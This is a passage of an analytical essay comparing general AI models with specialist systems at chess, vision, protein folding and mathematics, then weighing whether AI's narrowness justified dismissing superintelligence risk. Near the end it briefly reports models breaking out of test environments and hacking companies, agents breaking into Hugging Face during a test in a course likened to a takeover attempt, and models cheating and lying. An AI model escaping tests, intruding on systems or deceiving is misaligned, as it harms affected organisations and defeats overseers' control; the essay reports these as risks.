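Suppose the operator succeeds 60% of the time and the model 12%. The ratio of the model's success rate to the operator's is 0.2, so the robot can do far more than the model gets it to do. A ratio near 1 on every robot would mean that a general model can run robots and that engineers should work on better hands next. If the ratio came near 1 only after 100 demonstrations of each task, developers would have a general method for producing specialist models that needs little data.

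Researchers could test Brooks's claim by training two copies of the model for the same number of hours, one on video alone and one on video with recordings of touch and force. They would run both on robots with touch sensors, compare how well they strike matches, turn keys and screw in bulbs, then repeat the comparison with ten times the data. Brooks would be wrong about what video can teach if the copy trained on video alone caught up as the data grew, and right if it levelled off while the other kept improving.

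Each of these comparisons needs many attempts. Nguyen and colleagues used 25 per task, which gives a success rate of 84% a standard error of about seven percentage points. Reducing the error to two points would take more than 300 attempts per task.

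## Do general models match specialist systems?

In the blind robot test, general models beat robot models more often than they lost to them, which is surprising if a machine built for one job should do that job best. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, argued for that principle in Scientific American's *Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse*, published the week AlphaGo finished its match with Lee Sedol. When two otherwise equal devices compete, he wrote, "the winner will be the one that is more streamlined". A hand axe digs up roots better than a bare hand but cannot hold a spear. A hoe digs better still but cuts wood worse than the axe. Littman expected machines to overtake people at every well-defined task, because people are good at too many things to be the best at any one.

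Littman was comparing machines with people, but his argument also predicts that a specialist system will beat a general model, since a general model carries much that any single task does not need. This prediction is the strongest surviving part of the narrowness view because it holds even if one network can learn to do everything fairly well.

The argument holds only if someone can specify the task precisely and the competitors are equal apart from their breadth. A general model could therefore win where the task is hard to specify, or where its developers have spent far more than the specialist's developers have.

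### Chess

Chess meets the condition about precise specification as well as any task can. Players compare strength by Elo rating, and the expected score of a player rated d points above an opponent is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In 2016, Littman put the best chess program's rating at about 3100 and the best human player's at about 2900. A 200-point lead gives the program an expected score of 0.76 per game.

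General models started far behind specialist systems. *LLM CHESS* (2025) gave the best language model it tested, OpenAI's o3 on a low reasoning setting, a rating of about 758, only slightly better than an average player. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) tested newer models with more reasoning. Each model played 32 games against eight chess engines of known strength. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 2201 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 2071. The median grandmaster has a rating of 2730 on the same scale, which is based on fast games on the website Lichess.

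The engine Stockfish played these matches at reduced strength, with a limit on how many positions it could examine before each move. With 100 positions it rated 2085, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, and with 1,000 it rated 2597. By the Elo formula, Gemini 3.1 Pro would score about nine points in 100 games against the 1,000-position version. Unrestricted engines evaluate millions of positions a second, according to Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, so Stockfish can examine 100 in a tiny fraction of a second. GPT-5.6 Sol often cost more than $15 a game. A headline on Chessdom's *Kaggle AI Chess Exhibition Tournament LIVE* reports that full-strength Stockfish has passed 3700, although engine ratings use a different scale.

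A rating based on 32 games is only rough, and the test did not include GPT-6 Astra, but neither limitation comes close to explaining a gap this large.

The design of language models does not prevent them from playing chess well. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) describes a chess-trained network based on Llama, Meta's family of language models. The researchers estimated its rating at 2630 from games against Stockfish's levels, and put GPT-3.5 Turbo, a general model, at about 1750. The specialised network rated higher because its training concentrated on one game, as Littman would have predicted.

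### Standard vision tasks

*How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues, 2025) compared general models with specialist vision systems on long-studied computer vision tasks. Most of the general models could output only text, not outlines or depth maps, so the researchers broke each task into questions the models could answer. To locate a sheep, for example, they divided the picture into a three-by-three grid, asked which squares contained part of the sheep, threw away the rest and repeated the process on what was left.

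GPT-4o was the best general model at most of the tasks, and it trailed the specialists on all of them. It chose the right ImageNet label 77.2% of the time, compared with 90.9% for the specialist. It scored 44.9 out of 100 for labelling every part of a photograph, compared with 65.5 for the specialist. It correctly judged which of two regions was further from the camera 70.6% of the time, compared with 93.7% for a specialist's depth map and 54.2% for GPT-4o's own guesses from a blank image.

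Some of the gap could have come from the clumsy method, so the researchers put the specialists through the same steps. When the test required very exact boxes around objects, the leading specialist's score fell from 86.2 to 52.8, while GPT-4o scored 32.0. When the test accepted looser boxes, the method barely lowered the specialist's score, which was 90.1 against GPT-4o's 60.6. General models were worse at these tasks in 2025, but the method exaggerated the gap on only some of them.

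Ramachandran and colleagues expected models that can produce images to close much of the gap, and within a year one did. In *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026) built Vision Banana by further training Nano Banana Pro, Google's image generator, on its original training data with a small amount of vision data mixed in. To locate the skateboards in an image, for example, a user asks the model to paint every skateboard pure yellow, and a program then reads off the yellow pixels. The same weights handle every task, with only the prompt changing.

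The table compares Vision Banana with specialists that had trained on the image collection used in the test and with specialists that had not. All scores are out of 100.

| Task and test collection | Vision Banana | Best specialist new to the collection | Best specialist trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling every part of a street scene (Cityscapes) | 69.9 | 65.2 | 84.2 |
| Outlining an object from a description (RefCOCOg) | 73.8 | 73.4 | 83.8 |
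| Outlining an object from an indirect description (ReasonSeg) | 79.3 | 77.0 | 65.0 |
| Outlining each separate example of something (SA-Co/Gold) | 47.5 | 24.6 | 61.2 |

Vision Banana also slightly beat the best specialists at estimating distances and surface angles, and it generated pictures about as well as before. The researchers were testing their own model, and it had help from a Gemini model on the last two rows of the table. Still, the result is a big change from 2025. *MODUS* (2026) fits the same pattern, with one network trained on many kinds of data estimating depth about as well as systems made only for that.

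Specialists trained on the test's own collection won three of the four comparisons in the table, leading by more than 14 points on Cityscapes. A collection of street photographs has its own cameras, cities and rules for what counts as pavement, and a network learns these by training on thousands of its pictures. This training is the streamlining that Littman described. It helps much more with labeling pictures of the same kind than with labeling pictures from somewhere else.

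### Protein structure and weather

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts that shape from the order of the amino acids. DeepMind trained it on structures that biologists had worked out in laboratories and designed it to compare related proteins from many species. When two positions in the chain touch, a change at one tends to come with a change at the other as proteins evolve, so these comparisons give clues about which positions are close together. In the 2020 CASP contest, AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4 out of 100, and the organisers regard about 90 as comparable with laboratory methods.

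A language model trained on ordinary text has little data from which to learn to predict protein structures, because atomic coordinates rarely appear in books or web pages and a description in words does not determine them. A general model with access to a computer does better by running AlphaFold than by predicting structures itself. But the general method behind language models also works on proteins. Meta's ESMFold, released in 2022, relies on a transformer that learned to fill in missing amino acids in millions of protein sequences. It predicts structures much faster than AlphaFold 2 but somewhat less accurately.

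Weather forecasting is similar. DeepMind's GraphCast (2023), which only forecasts weather, learned from about four decades of reconstructed past weather, arranged as numbers on a grid covering the Earth. It beat the leading European physics-based forecast on about 90% of 1,380 measures and produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip. Text about the weather does not contain the pressure and wind speed at every point on the grid.

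### Mathematics olympiads

Specialist systems also led at first in mathematics. In July 2024, DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof combined a language model with AlphaZero's method and wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. AlphaGeometry 2 handled only geometry problems. People had to translate the problems into a formal language beforehand, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

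At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a version of Gemini solved five of the six problems, working in ordinary English within the contestants' time limit. It scored 35 points, the minimum for a gold medal. OpenAI reported the same score for an experimental general model, although former medallists, rather than the contest's graders, marked its work.

The two years had different problems, so the scores are not directly comparable. Gemini was also partly specialised, because DeepMind had trained this version to reason about mathematics and given it a collection of good solutions and some general advice on olympiad problems. Specialist systems continued to improve too. Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, proved five of the 2025 problems in Lean. The general models' clearest advantage was that they could read the problems themselves, whereas people had to translate them into Lean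 for AlphaProof.

### Why the answer differs between domains

Olympiad problems are stated in words and draw on many areas of mathematics that people have written about at length, so pretraining on text is useful preparation. Developers can also add reinforcement learning, because a program or a grader can check the final answer. For predicting protein shapes and weather, most of the useful data are numbers that text models get little of in training.

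Chess is different again, because general models have been trained on a great deal of text about it. They lose to specialist systems because repeating a small evaluation millions of times works better than reasoning at length about a few moves. A language model uses many tokens to consider each position, and each token requires a calculation with all or much of the network. Littman's overhead is large here, and making up for it with more reasoning takes a lot of computation.

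Competing systems are also seldom equal in the way Littman assumed. A company can justify spending enormous sums on a general model because millions of people will use it for thousands of purposes. The maker of a street-scene labeller or a geometry prover can't spend as much. If the general model's training contains what the task needs, the extra spending can outweigh the overhead, as it seems to have done at the olympiad. Littman's argument suggests that a specialist with the same funding would win, but for most tasks nobody will spend that much on one.

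### The jagged frontier

Performance also varies within a single model, which can do one task well and then fail at another that people find easier. Mollick's term "jagged AGI" refers to this uneven mix of abilities.

The word "jagged" comes from a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. They gave 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group realistic tasks, some with access to GPT-4 and some without. On 18 tasks within the model's abilities, such as proposing and marketing a new kind of shoe, consultants with GPT-4 finished 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40% better. The researchers also designed a task that required combining a spreadsheet with interview notes, which looked about as hard but which GPT-4 tended to get wrong. On that task, consultants who used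 the model were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked without it.

GPT-4 is long obsolete, but newer models are still uneven. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had general models play one another at chess, poker and Werewolf, a party game in which eight players talk and vote to find the two secret werewolves among them. Every pair of models played 40 games of chess and 20,000 hands of two-player poker. To reduce the effect of luck, they played each series of poker deals twice, with the seats and cards swapped. The table shows where four of the models finished.

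| Model | Chess (11 models) | Poker (10 models) | Werewolf (8 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1st | 8th | 1st |
| GPT-5.2 | 4th | 1st | 3rd |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8th | 4th | 4th |
| Grok 4 | 5th | 3rd | 7th |

On Google's Game Arena platform, Gemini 3 Pro was the best chess player but lost money at poker. It played far too cautiously, folding 43.8% of its hands when the opponent opened with a raise, compared with 7.6% for GPT-5.2. This shows that a model's ranking in one strategy game is a poor guide to its ranking in another. The result alone does not show that models are more uneven in their abilities than people, since a strong chess player who took up poker might make the same mistake. A bias by Google towards its own models would not explain Gemini's poor poker results.

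### How often is a model reliable?

Scores can hide unevenness by averaging over it. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tries to describe a model's reliability with a time horizon. It collects tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do them. It then fits a curve for the chance that a model succeeds at a task that takes people t minutes. The curve can be written

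p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

where h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, was about 4 hours 49 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only about 27 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a much shorter 50% horizon, about 2 hours 42 minutes, but a slightly longer 80% horizon of 32 minutes. The choice between them would depend on how much failure is acceptable.

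The two figures for Claude Opus 4.5 imply a k of about 0.58, which is a shallow curve. If the curve holds for very short tasks, the model would reach 95% reliability only on tasks that take people about two minutes or less. A jagged profile would produce a shallow curve, because the model fails at some short tasks and succeeds at some very long ones when a task's length for people is a poor guide to its difficulty for the model.

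The time horizons METR measures have since grown much longer. In May 2026, METR estimated a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and said its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons.

Partial credit can make a model look more dependable than it is. OSWorld 2.0, which tests models on operating a desktop computer, distinguishes completing a task from getting part of it right. A model that did nine of the ten steps in every task would have a partial score of 90% but complete no tasks. How useful it would be depends on whether someone could do the remaining step.

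Bhaskar and colleagues' chess puzzles show the same gap. GPT-5.6 Sol's first move avoided a serious mistake in 81.9% of the puzzles, but the whole sequence of moves it predicted was free of mistakes in 65.1%. On ordinary positions, the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna scored 73.6% on the first move and 47.1% on the whole sequence.

### Is the unevenness shrinking or moving?

General models have improved in many of the areas where they were weakest. At chess, they have gone from beginners to strong club players. In vision, they were well behind specialist models but now match those that were not trained for the test. They have also largely closed the gap on two versions of the ARC puzzles. They now attempt physical tasks, but perform poorly.

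General models' strongest abilities have also improved, but not always together. In Ramachandran and colleagues' tests, the reasoning model o4-mini was better than GPT-4o at judging depth (74.1% against 70.6%) but much worse at labelling ImageNet photographs (55.9% against 77.2%). Reasoning was not the only difference, since o4-mini was a smaller model and did better when given fewer pictures at a time.

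Developers can also train on cases like those in a known test, as they may have done with the ARC puzzles, so the next failure appears somewhere nobody has tested. This makes it hard to measure whether the unevenness is shrinking overall. The evidence suggests that general models' worst performance has improved a lot on most tasks measured repeatedly, but users still cannot predict from a model's best performance where it will fail.

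### General models that use specialist tools

A general model does not have to beat a specialist if it can use one, as people use calculators. Software can give a language model a list of programs, the model writes which one to run and with what input, and the software returns the result as text. The specialist keeps its streamlined design, and the general model works out what the user wants and which tool would help.

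Some of the specialists in the vision table were already part of such a combination. The description tests used SAM 3, Meta's system for outlining objects, with Gemini 2.5 Pro interpreting the description. On SA-Co/Gold, SAM 3 improved from 54.1 alone to 61.2 when paired with a language model fine-tuned for the purpose.

General models can also write specialist programs. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) examined chess engines that AI coding agents had written in many programming languages. The best, written in Java, reached a rating of about 2096 against engines of known strength, while one of the weakest reached about 520. Sessions in which the agent tested its work against more levels of Stockfish tended to produce stronger engines. Even the best was much weaker than a full-strength engine, but once written, it can play any number of games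 without the model.

Bhaskar and colleagues joined a specialist to a general model more closely. Their system, QUEEN, connects a chess network with 240 million weights to a small language model through extra layers that let the language model use the chess network's analysis of the board for every word it writes. They trained the connection with questions about the board, such as which pieces could give check. Then they repeated a version of AlphaZero's training cycle using written explanations. QUEEN explained the positions that would follow its three best moves, another language model combined those explanations into one for the original position, and the researchers trained QUEEN on the combined explanation.

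After seven rounds, QUEEN's rating had risen from 1782 to 2697, well above GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. An early version lost every game when the researchers replaced its chess network with a written list of the pieces. QUEEN remained weaker than its chess network playing alone, so explaining moves still reduced its playing strength. Its explanations also used chess ideas less accurately than GPT-5.6 Sol's, scoring 2.76 out of 5 against 3.61. Sol was also the judge, which may have raised its own score, but Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledged that QUEEN tended to invent tactical patterns.

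### Drexler's services and Bundy's zoo

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, forecast a world of many bounded AI systems, which he called "comprehensive AI services". He objected to the habit of imagining advanced AI as one mind with its own goals. He preferred to look at how people produce AI systems and at the tasks those systems perform for people. Translation was one of his examples of a service that could become superhuman without becoming a general agent.

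Drexler treats developing new services as a task that AI systems might do. If they can, a collection of separate products can expand to cover almost anything people want, and the whole would be general even if every part were bounded. On this view, general intelligence is the ability to develop new abilities, and it does not require a single self-improving agent.

The coding agents that wrote chess engines are a small example of a service that develops services. Vision Banana also fits part of Drexler's forecast, since developers sell general models through bounded tasks such as editing a picture or answering a question. Drexler allowed for broad knowledge inside a bounded service, and pointed out that translation systems were already trained on open-ended collections of text.

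He was less accurate about how developers would build broad abilities. He thought the best way was to combine focused ones, but GPT-3 and its successors gained most of their skills in a single network that learned to predict text. Today's services often run on the same set of weights with different instructions, so a service limited to one task may still depend on a general model.

Bundy had also expected AI to automate work through a coalition of systems from his "zoo" of specialised machines, each with a narrow task. He thought people would have to run the coalition by directing the work, noticing when a task was beyond a system's abilities and dealing with unusual cases. Drexler also wanted people to guide the work, but he expected AI to take over much of the development that Bundy left to researchers.

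The specialists in Bundy's zoo still exist, and AlphaFold, GraphCast and Stockfish outperform any unaided language model at their own tasks. The main change is that a general model can now do much of the directing. When Gemini passes a description to SAM 3, it acts as the switch that Bundy considered inadequate, but it can also interpret the request and use SAM 3's output in its next step. QUEEN combines the two systems' calculations, which is closer to the integration Bundy said a switch could not provide.

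General models are less suited to the other part of the job, recognizing when a question is beyond a system's abilities. Bundy wanted every AI system to contain a model of its own limits and warn people when a request exceeded them, for example when a medical program was given a disease it did not cover. Those limits are fairly easy to define for a chess engine but much harder for a model that accepts any question and fails in unexpected places. In the consulting experiment, even trained professionals often did not notice that GPT-4 had given them the wrong answer.

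## Did narrowness justify dismissing the risk?

In the 2010s, the public heard warnings that machines might become far more intelligent than people and escape human control. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom made this case in his book *Superintelligence*. Some of the researchers who called AlphaGo narrow also thought its narrowness was a reason not to worry about this risk yet.

### The unstated premise

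Etzioni thought malevolent AI was reasonable to consider over 50 or 100 years or more, but not urgent. He told Inverse, an online magazine, that programmers would first have to turn "narrow, highly engineered systems" such as AlphaGo into a general one.

The argument that superintelligence is not a present concern because today's systems are narrow also assumes that the move from narrow to general AI will be slow, or that people will see it coming early enough to prepare. Someone in 2016 could have agreed that every existing system was narrow, expected a general one by 2020, and wanted safety work to start at once.

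AlphaGo's narrowness in 2016 could not support this premise, which was about how long it would take to build general systems, something nobody had yet done. Etzioni looked for evidence in expert opinion.

### The survey of AAAI fellows

In March 2016, the month AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, the main American AI society, the AAAI, sent a one-question survey to 193 of its fellows on Etzioni's behalf, and 80 replied. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) gives the wording and results. The survey quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence (an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including science, wisdom and social skills) and asked the fellows when they thought "we will achieve" it.

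| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni reported the results that September in MIT Technology Review, under a headline saying that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He counted anything over 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", which covered 92.5% of the replies. BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* (2025) reprints some of the fellows' comments. One guessed "Centuries most likely". Another made the narrowness argument that people can write "single-purpose programs" to compete with humans, but the world is not divided into single problems.

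The survey asked for a date but not a probability, which limits what it can show about risk. If every fellow had thought there was a 40% chance of superintelligence by 2041, that would have been an excellent reason to start preparing. But all of them could still have answered "more than 25 years", and the results would have looked the same as if they had all put the chance at 1%.

### Dafoe and Russell's reply

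Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied to Etzioni in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that the survey had asked about timing, not danger. Russell had taken part and answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni's reading counted one of the experts best known for worrying about AI among those who saw no threat.

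Bostrom had written that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being near, and he thought the dates experts gave in his surveys tended to be too early. Dafoe and Russell asked whether people should also ignore climate change because its worst effects are decades away.

They had better evidence about danger in Bostrom's survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers, which did ask about it. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". That 15% combines both outcomes, and only the second means an existential catastrophe, so the result does not show how many of them feared extinction.

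Dafoe and Russell also recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine" in September 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story is a good warning against confident dismissals by experts, but it is a single case picked with hindsight, so it doesn't show how often such dismissals turn out to be wrong.

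Etzioni apologised for quoting a fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He maintained that claims about the risk should rest on data and ended by saying that "time will tell".

### The case for attending to other things

The dismissers' best defence, which does not depend on dates, is that the fears distracted people from real problems such as unemployment, privacy and fairness. In Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020), a published conversation, Etzioni said that he, Brooks and many others held this view and thought the fears were overblown. He also worried that people obsessed with catastrophe would overlook benefits such as self-driving cars, which might reduce the 40,000 deaths a year on American roads.

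Researchers and governments have limited attention, and AI was already doing real harm. An engineer who finds that a credit-scoring program discriminates can correct it and check the result. In 2016, anyone working on the safety of superintelligence had to guess what it would be like, and much of that work might have proved useless.

Fear of far-off machines could also distort policy. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) describes sceptics who think talk of doomsday could lead to rules favouring the largest companies. It also quotes LeCun, who sees centralised control of AI as the biggest danger because people will get their information through AI. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* complains broadly that the fear drowns out more sober discussion. It also argues that AI is more likely to help against threats such as pandemics and asteroids than to become a threat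 itself.

Marcus gives the most specific version in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, an essay from early 2026. He argues that people who warned of imminent AGI wanted to slow AI down but sped it up. In his account, their warnings gave AI companies free publicity and helped persuade the White House that language models were vital to the nation, and governments then began to use unreliable systems in war.

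These are good reasons to divide effort between near and remote problems and to avoid exaggeration, but weaker reasons to do no work on the remote ones. It is also unclear how much attention concern about superintelligence took away from privacy or fairness, since none of these critics measured it.

Before the 2024 elections, Etzioni spent more than a year running a non-profit that built tools to detect faked media. He later said that deepfakes had not significantly changed the results, according to GeekWire's *Agents, OpenAI, deepfakes and the messy reality of the AI boom*. But he did not conclude that preparing had been a mistake, because the technology had become cheaper and he expected worse to come. People who prepared early for superintelligence can defend themselves in the same way.

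### Etzioni's warning signs

Etzioni made the hidden premise explicit in a 2020 article. Tired of speculation on both sides, he proposed looking for "canaries", early signs that human-level AI was approaching. He named four: a program that formulates its own learning problems, a car that drives as well as a person, an AI doctor that can do the whole job, and a machine that can hold a substantial conversation on a rich topic. As an example of how machines fell short on the last, Amazon's Alexa had just failed to help him with a trophy that was too large for his carry-on bag. If one of these signs appeared, he wrote, there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide which lines AI must not cross.

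A critic on LessWrong reprinted the article with comments in *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"*. The critic agreed that the signs were sensible and mostly far off, but asked why people should wait for them. If the arrival of an AI doctor meant that human-level AI was close, that would be a bad time to start a difficult task that might take many years. The critic compared waiting to cutting funds for pandemic preparation until a local epidemic starts to spread.

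Etzioni had also likened Bostrom's reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite penalty makes even a very improbable belief worth acting on. The critic answered that people wear seat belts and insure their houses against events less likely than the early arrival of human-level AI. The AAAI survey supports the critic, since six of the 80 fellows (7.5%) expected superintelligence within 25 years, too large a share to treat the danger as one of Pascal's tiny probabilities.

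The first of Etzioni's warning signs to appear was the conversational one, less than three years later, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. It is less clear whether the others have appeared. Waymo's taxis carry passengers without a driver, but they sometimes ask remote staff for help. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when the cars sent so many requests about dark traffic lights that cars waiting for replies blocked intersections. Current models perform too unevenly to meet Etzioni's standard for an AI doctor. SIMA 2 partly met the standard of formulating its own learning problems, since a Gemini model set its tasks, but people had designed that setup.

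Nobody knows yet how much time these signs leave, but preparation has been slow. TVW reports that models have broken out of test environments and hacked real companies. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training models on human feedback, said in lectures in late 2026 that no available remedy for models' cheating and lying was dependable yet (*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* introduces the lectures). Four years after the first sign appeared, nobody had finished the work that Etzioni expected there would be ample time for.

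### Yudkowsky's "world-wrecking assumption"

In his 2017 post on AlphaGo Zero, Yudkowsky asked people to write this kind of premise down. He was answering Hanson, but his point applies equally to Etzioni. He said that for AI to gain abilities slowly across many fields, the world would have to contain a great deal of knowledge that even a very fast thinker would find hard to acquire, and AI systems would have to be unable to absorb it quickly from the people who had gathered it over centuries.

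He called this a "world-wrecking assumption", meaning one whose failure would be disastrous, and wanted people to watch for evidence against it. This was good advice even for people who thought the assumption was probably true, because watching would take little effort and early warning might matter enormously if they were wrong.

In single training runs, language models then absorbed a large part of what people have written, so the assumption failed for written knowledge. It has held up better for physical skill, where robots still lack data. No disaster followed in the six years after GPT-3, so Yudkowsky overstated how much depended on the assumption. But its failure removed a main reason for expecting a long gap between narrow and general systems.

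### Later forecasts

The AAAI fellows' answers covered three periods: up to March 2026, from then until March 2041, and after that. The table shows them alongside some later forecasts. The forecasts use different definitions, and superintelligence is a much higher bar than AGI.

| Forecasters | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AAAI fellows, 2016 | Superintelligence | After March 2041 or never (92.5% of replies) |
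| AI experts, in a survey before 2026 | 50% chance that AI can do all human jobs | 2116 |
| Superforecasters, in a survey before 2026 | 50% chance of AGI | 2081 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 (median) |
| The institute's superforecasters, 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 (median) |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
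| AI Futures Project | Superintelligence | 1 to 10 years from now |

Superforecasters are people with unusually good forecasting records. The two older surveys come from *The case for AGI by 2030*, an online discussion that cites them second-hand. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) uses a demanding definition of AGI: a system better than the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical job. Metaculus is a website that combines its users' predictions. The AI Futures Project, a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, gave its range in a scenario described in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* (September 2026).

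None of the fellows expected superintelligence within ten years, and they were right. CBS News reported six months after the deadline that it did not exist. Nothing has refuted the 92.5% either, who will be wrong only if superintelligence arrives by March 2041. The institute's typical expert doesn't expect even AGI until 2050, and so would still answer "more than 25 years" on the 2016 form. Metaculus users and the AI Futures Project expect earlier dates, and would probably have joined the six fellows who said 10 to 25 years.

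People close to the AI companies tend to expect superintelligence sooner. Christiano thinks progress will probably become much faster within a year or two, as AI takes over AI research. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote in November 2026 that "Superintelligence is arriving", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Zvi Mowshowitz was more cautious that month, writing in *AI #195* that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue, and might not. Insiders' views are worth knowing because they see unreleased systems, but they also chose this work partly because they expected it to succeed.

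Researchers' views on the danger of AI do not depend in any simple way on when they expect human-level AI. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, told TVW that the median AI researcher in AI Impacts' surveys gives roughly a 10% chance that AI "kills us all" if development continues. The figure is approximate, since Scher was summarising from a conversation and his institute campaigns on this issue. If it is about right, many researchers who expect human-level AI to be decades away also think it could be catastrophic, as Dafoe and Russell argued in 2016.

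### What Etzioni, Brooks and Marcus think now

Etzioni has given up the premise that AI is narrow. In December 2023 he said the year's biggest surprise was that "AI used to be narrow" and that general tools had emerged, according to GeekWire's *NY Times vs Microsoft, plus Oren Etzioni on AI in 2023*. He thought nobody had expected this to happen so quickly. But he is still fairly calm about superintelligence. In early 2026 he rejected a claim by Microsoft's AI chief that a new digital species was emerging and said the systems were "still tools", though powerful ones. He complained that an agent can save an hour and a half on one request and produce garbage on a nearly identical one.

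Etzioni's view of AI's economic effects has become more dramatic. In a 2026 column, *The AI white collar displacement debate*, he argued that mass job losses were coming, though they would take longer than many people expect, and predicted "major economic and perhaps social upheaval". His argument did not rely on AI being narrow. He expected institutions to slow the change and the falling price of computing to speed it up.

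Brooks's views have changed less. In January 2026 he wrote, "Did I see LLMs coming? No and yes." In 2018 he predicted that a new big thing in AI would become generally accepted between 2023 and 2027, and that somebody had already written its key paper. He was right on both counts but did not know the new thing would be language models. Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, still expects no robot as intelligent and attentive as a dog before 2048, and none before 2050 that understands its own existence or other people as a six-year-old does. These forecasts concern robots, and he did not discuss superintelligence.

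In an earlier essay on language models, *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, Brooks wrote that the competence of AI systems tends to be "very narrow" and that language models do not reason. The second claim is hard to reconcile with their later olympiad results, unless reasoning means only what people do. He also warned that brittle systems could cause economic and perhaps safety upheavals unless developers restrict where people use them. Brooks thus saw danger in the same narrowness that Etzioni had cited as a reason for calm.

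Marcus still thinks AGI is not near, but he does not infer that AI is safe, and he also worries about unreliable systems in use. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027. In an October 2025 lecture, he called language models "deeply flawed imitators" and said society was making a trillion-dollar bet that AGI was close, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. Months later, OpenAI's Brockman told an interviewer that he was "70 to 80% there".

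### Was the argument reasonable, and did its conclusion hold?

Given the evidence in 2016, it was reasonable to expect no superintelligence for at least ten years. The systems were narrow, earlier waves of excitement had ended in disappointment, and all 80 fellows agreed. It was also reasonable for most researchers to keep working on present problems.

The stronger conclusion, that nobody needed to worry yet, was a poor inference even then. It required general systems to take longer to arrive than the safety work would take, and nobody knew how long either would take. Three-quarters of the fellows thought superintelligence would come eventually. Dafoe and Russell made the main objection within weeks.

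The premise about speed then proved wrong. GPT-3 appeared about four years after the survey, and by 2023 Etzioni was describing general tools as a surprise. His forecast that superintelligence was more than 25 years away, however, could still prove right.

The survey's definition also implied that the danger begins only when a machine surpasses people in practically every field. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while taking a test. Christiano thinks the attack followed much the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, though the agents did not treat people as obstacles or try to seize complete control. The agents needed to be good at hacking and working together, but not at social judgement or folding laundry.

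The psychologist Steven Pinker still argues for calm, partly by saying that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that later models will eventually surpass people. The trend does not guarantee this. But Pinker's premise, which resembles Bundy's, would not make people safe even if it always held, because a system that is bad at many things can still do great harm with the few it does well.
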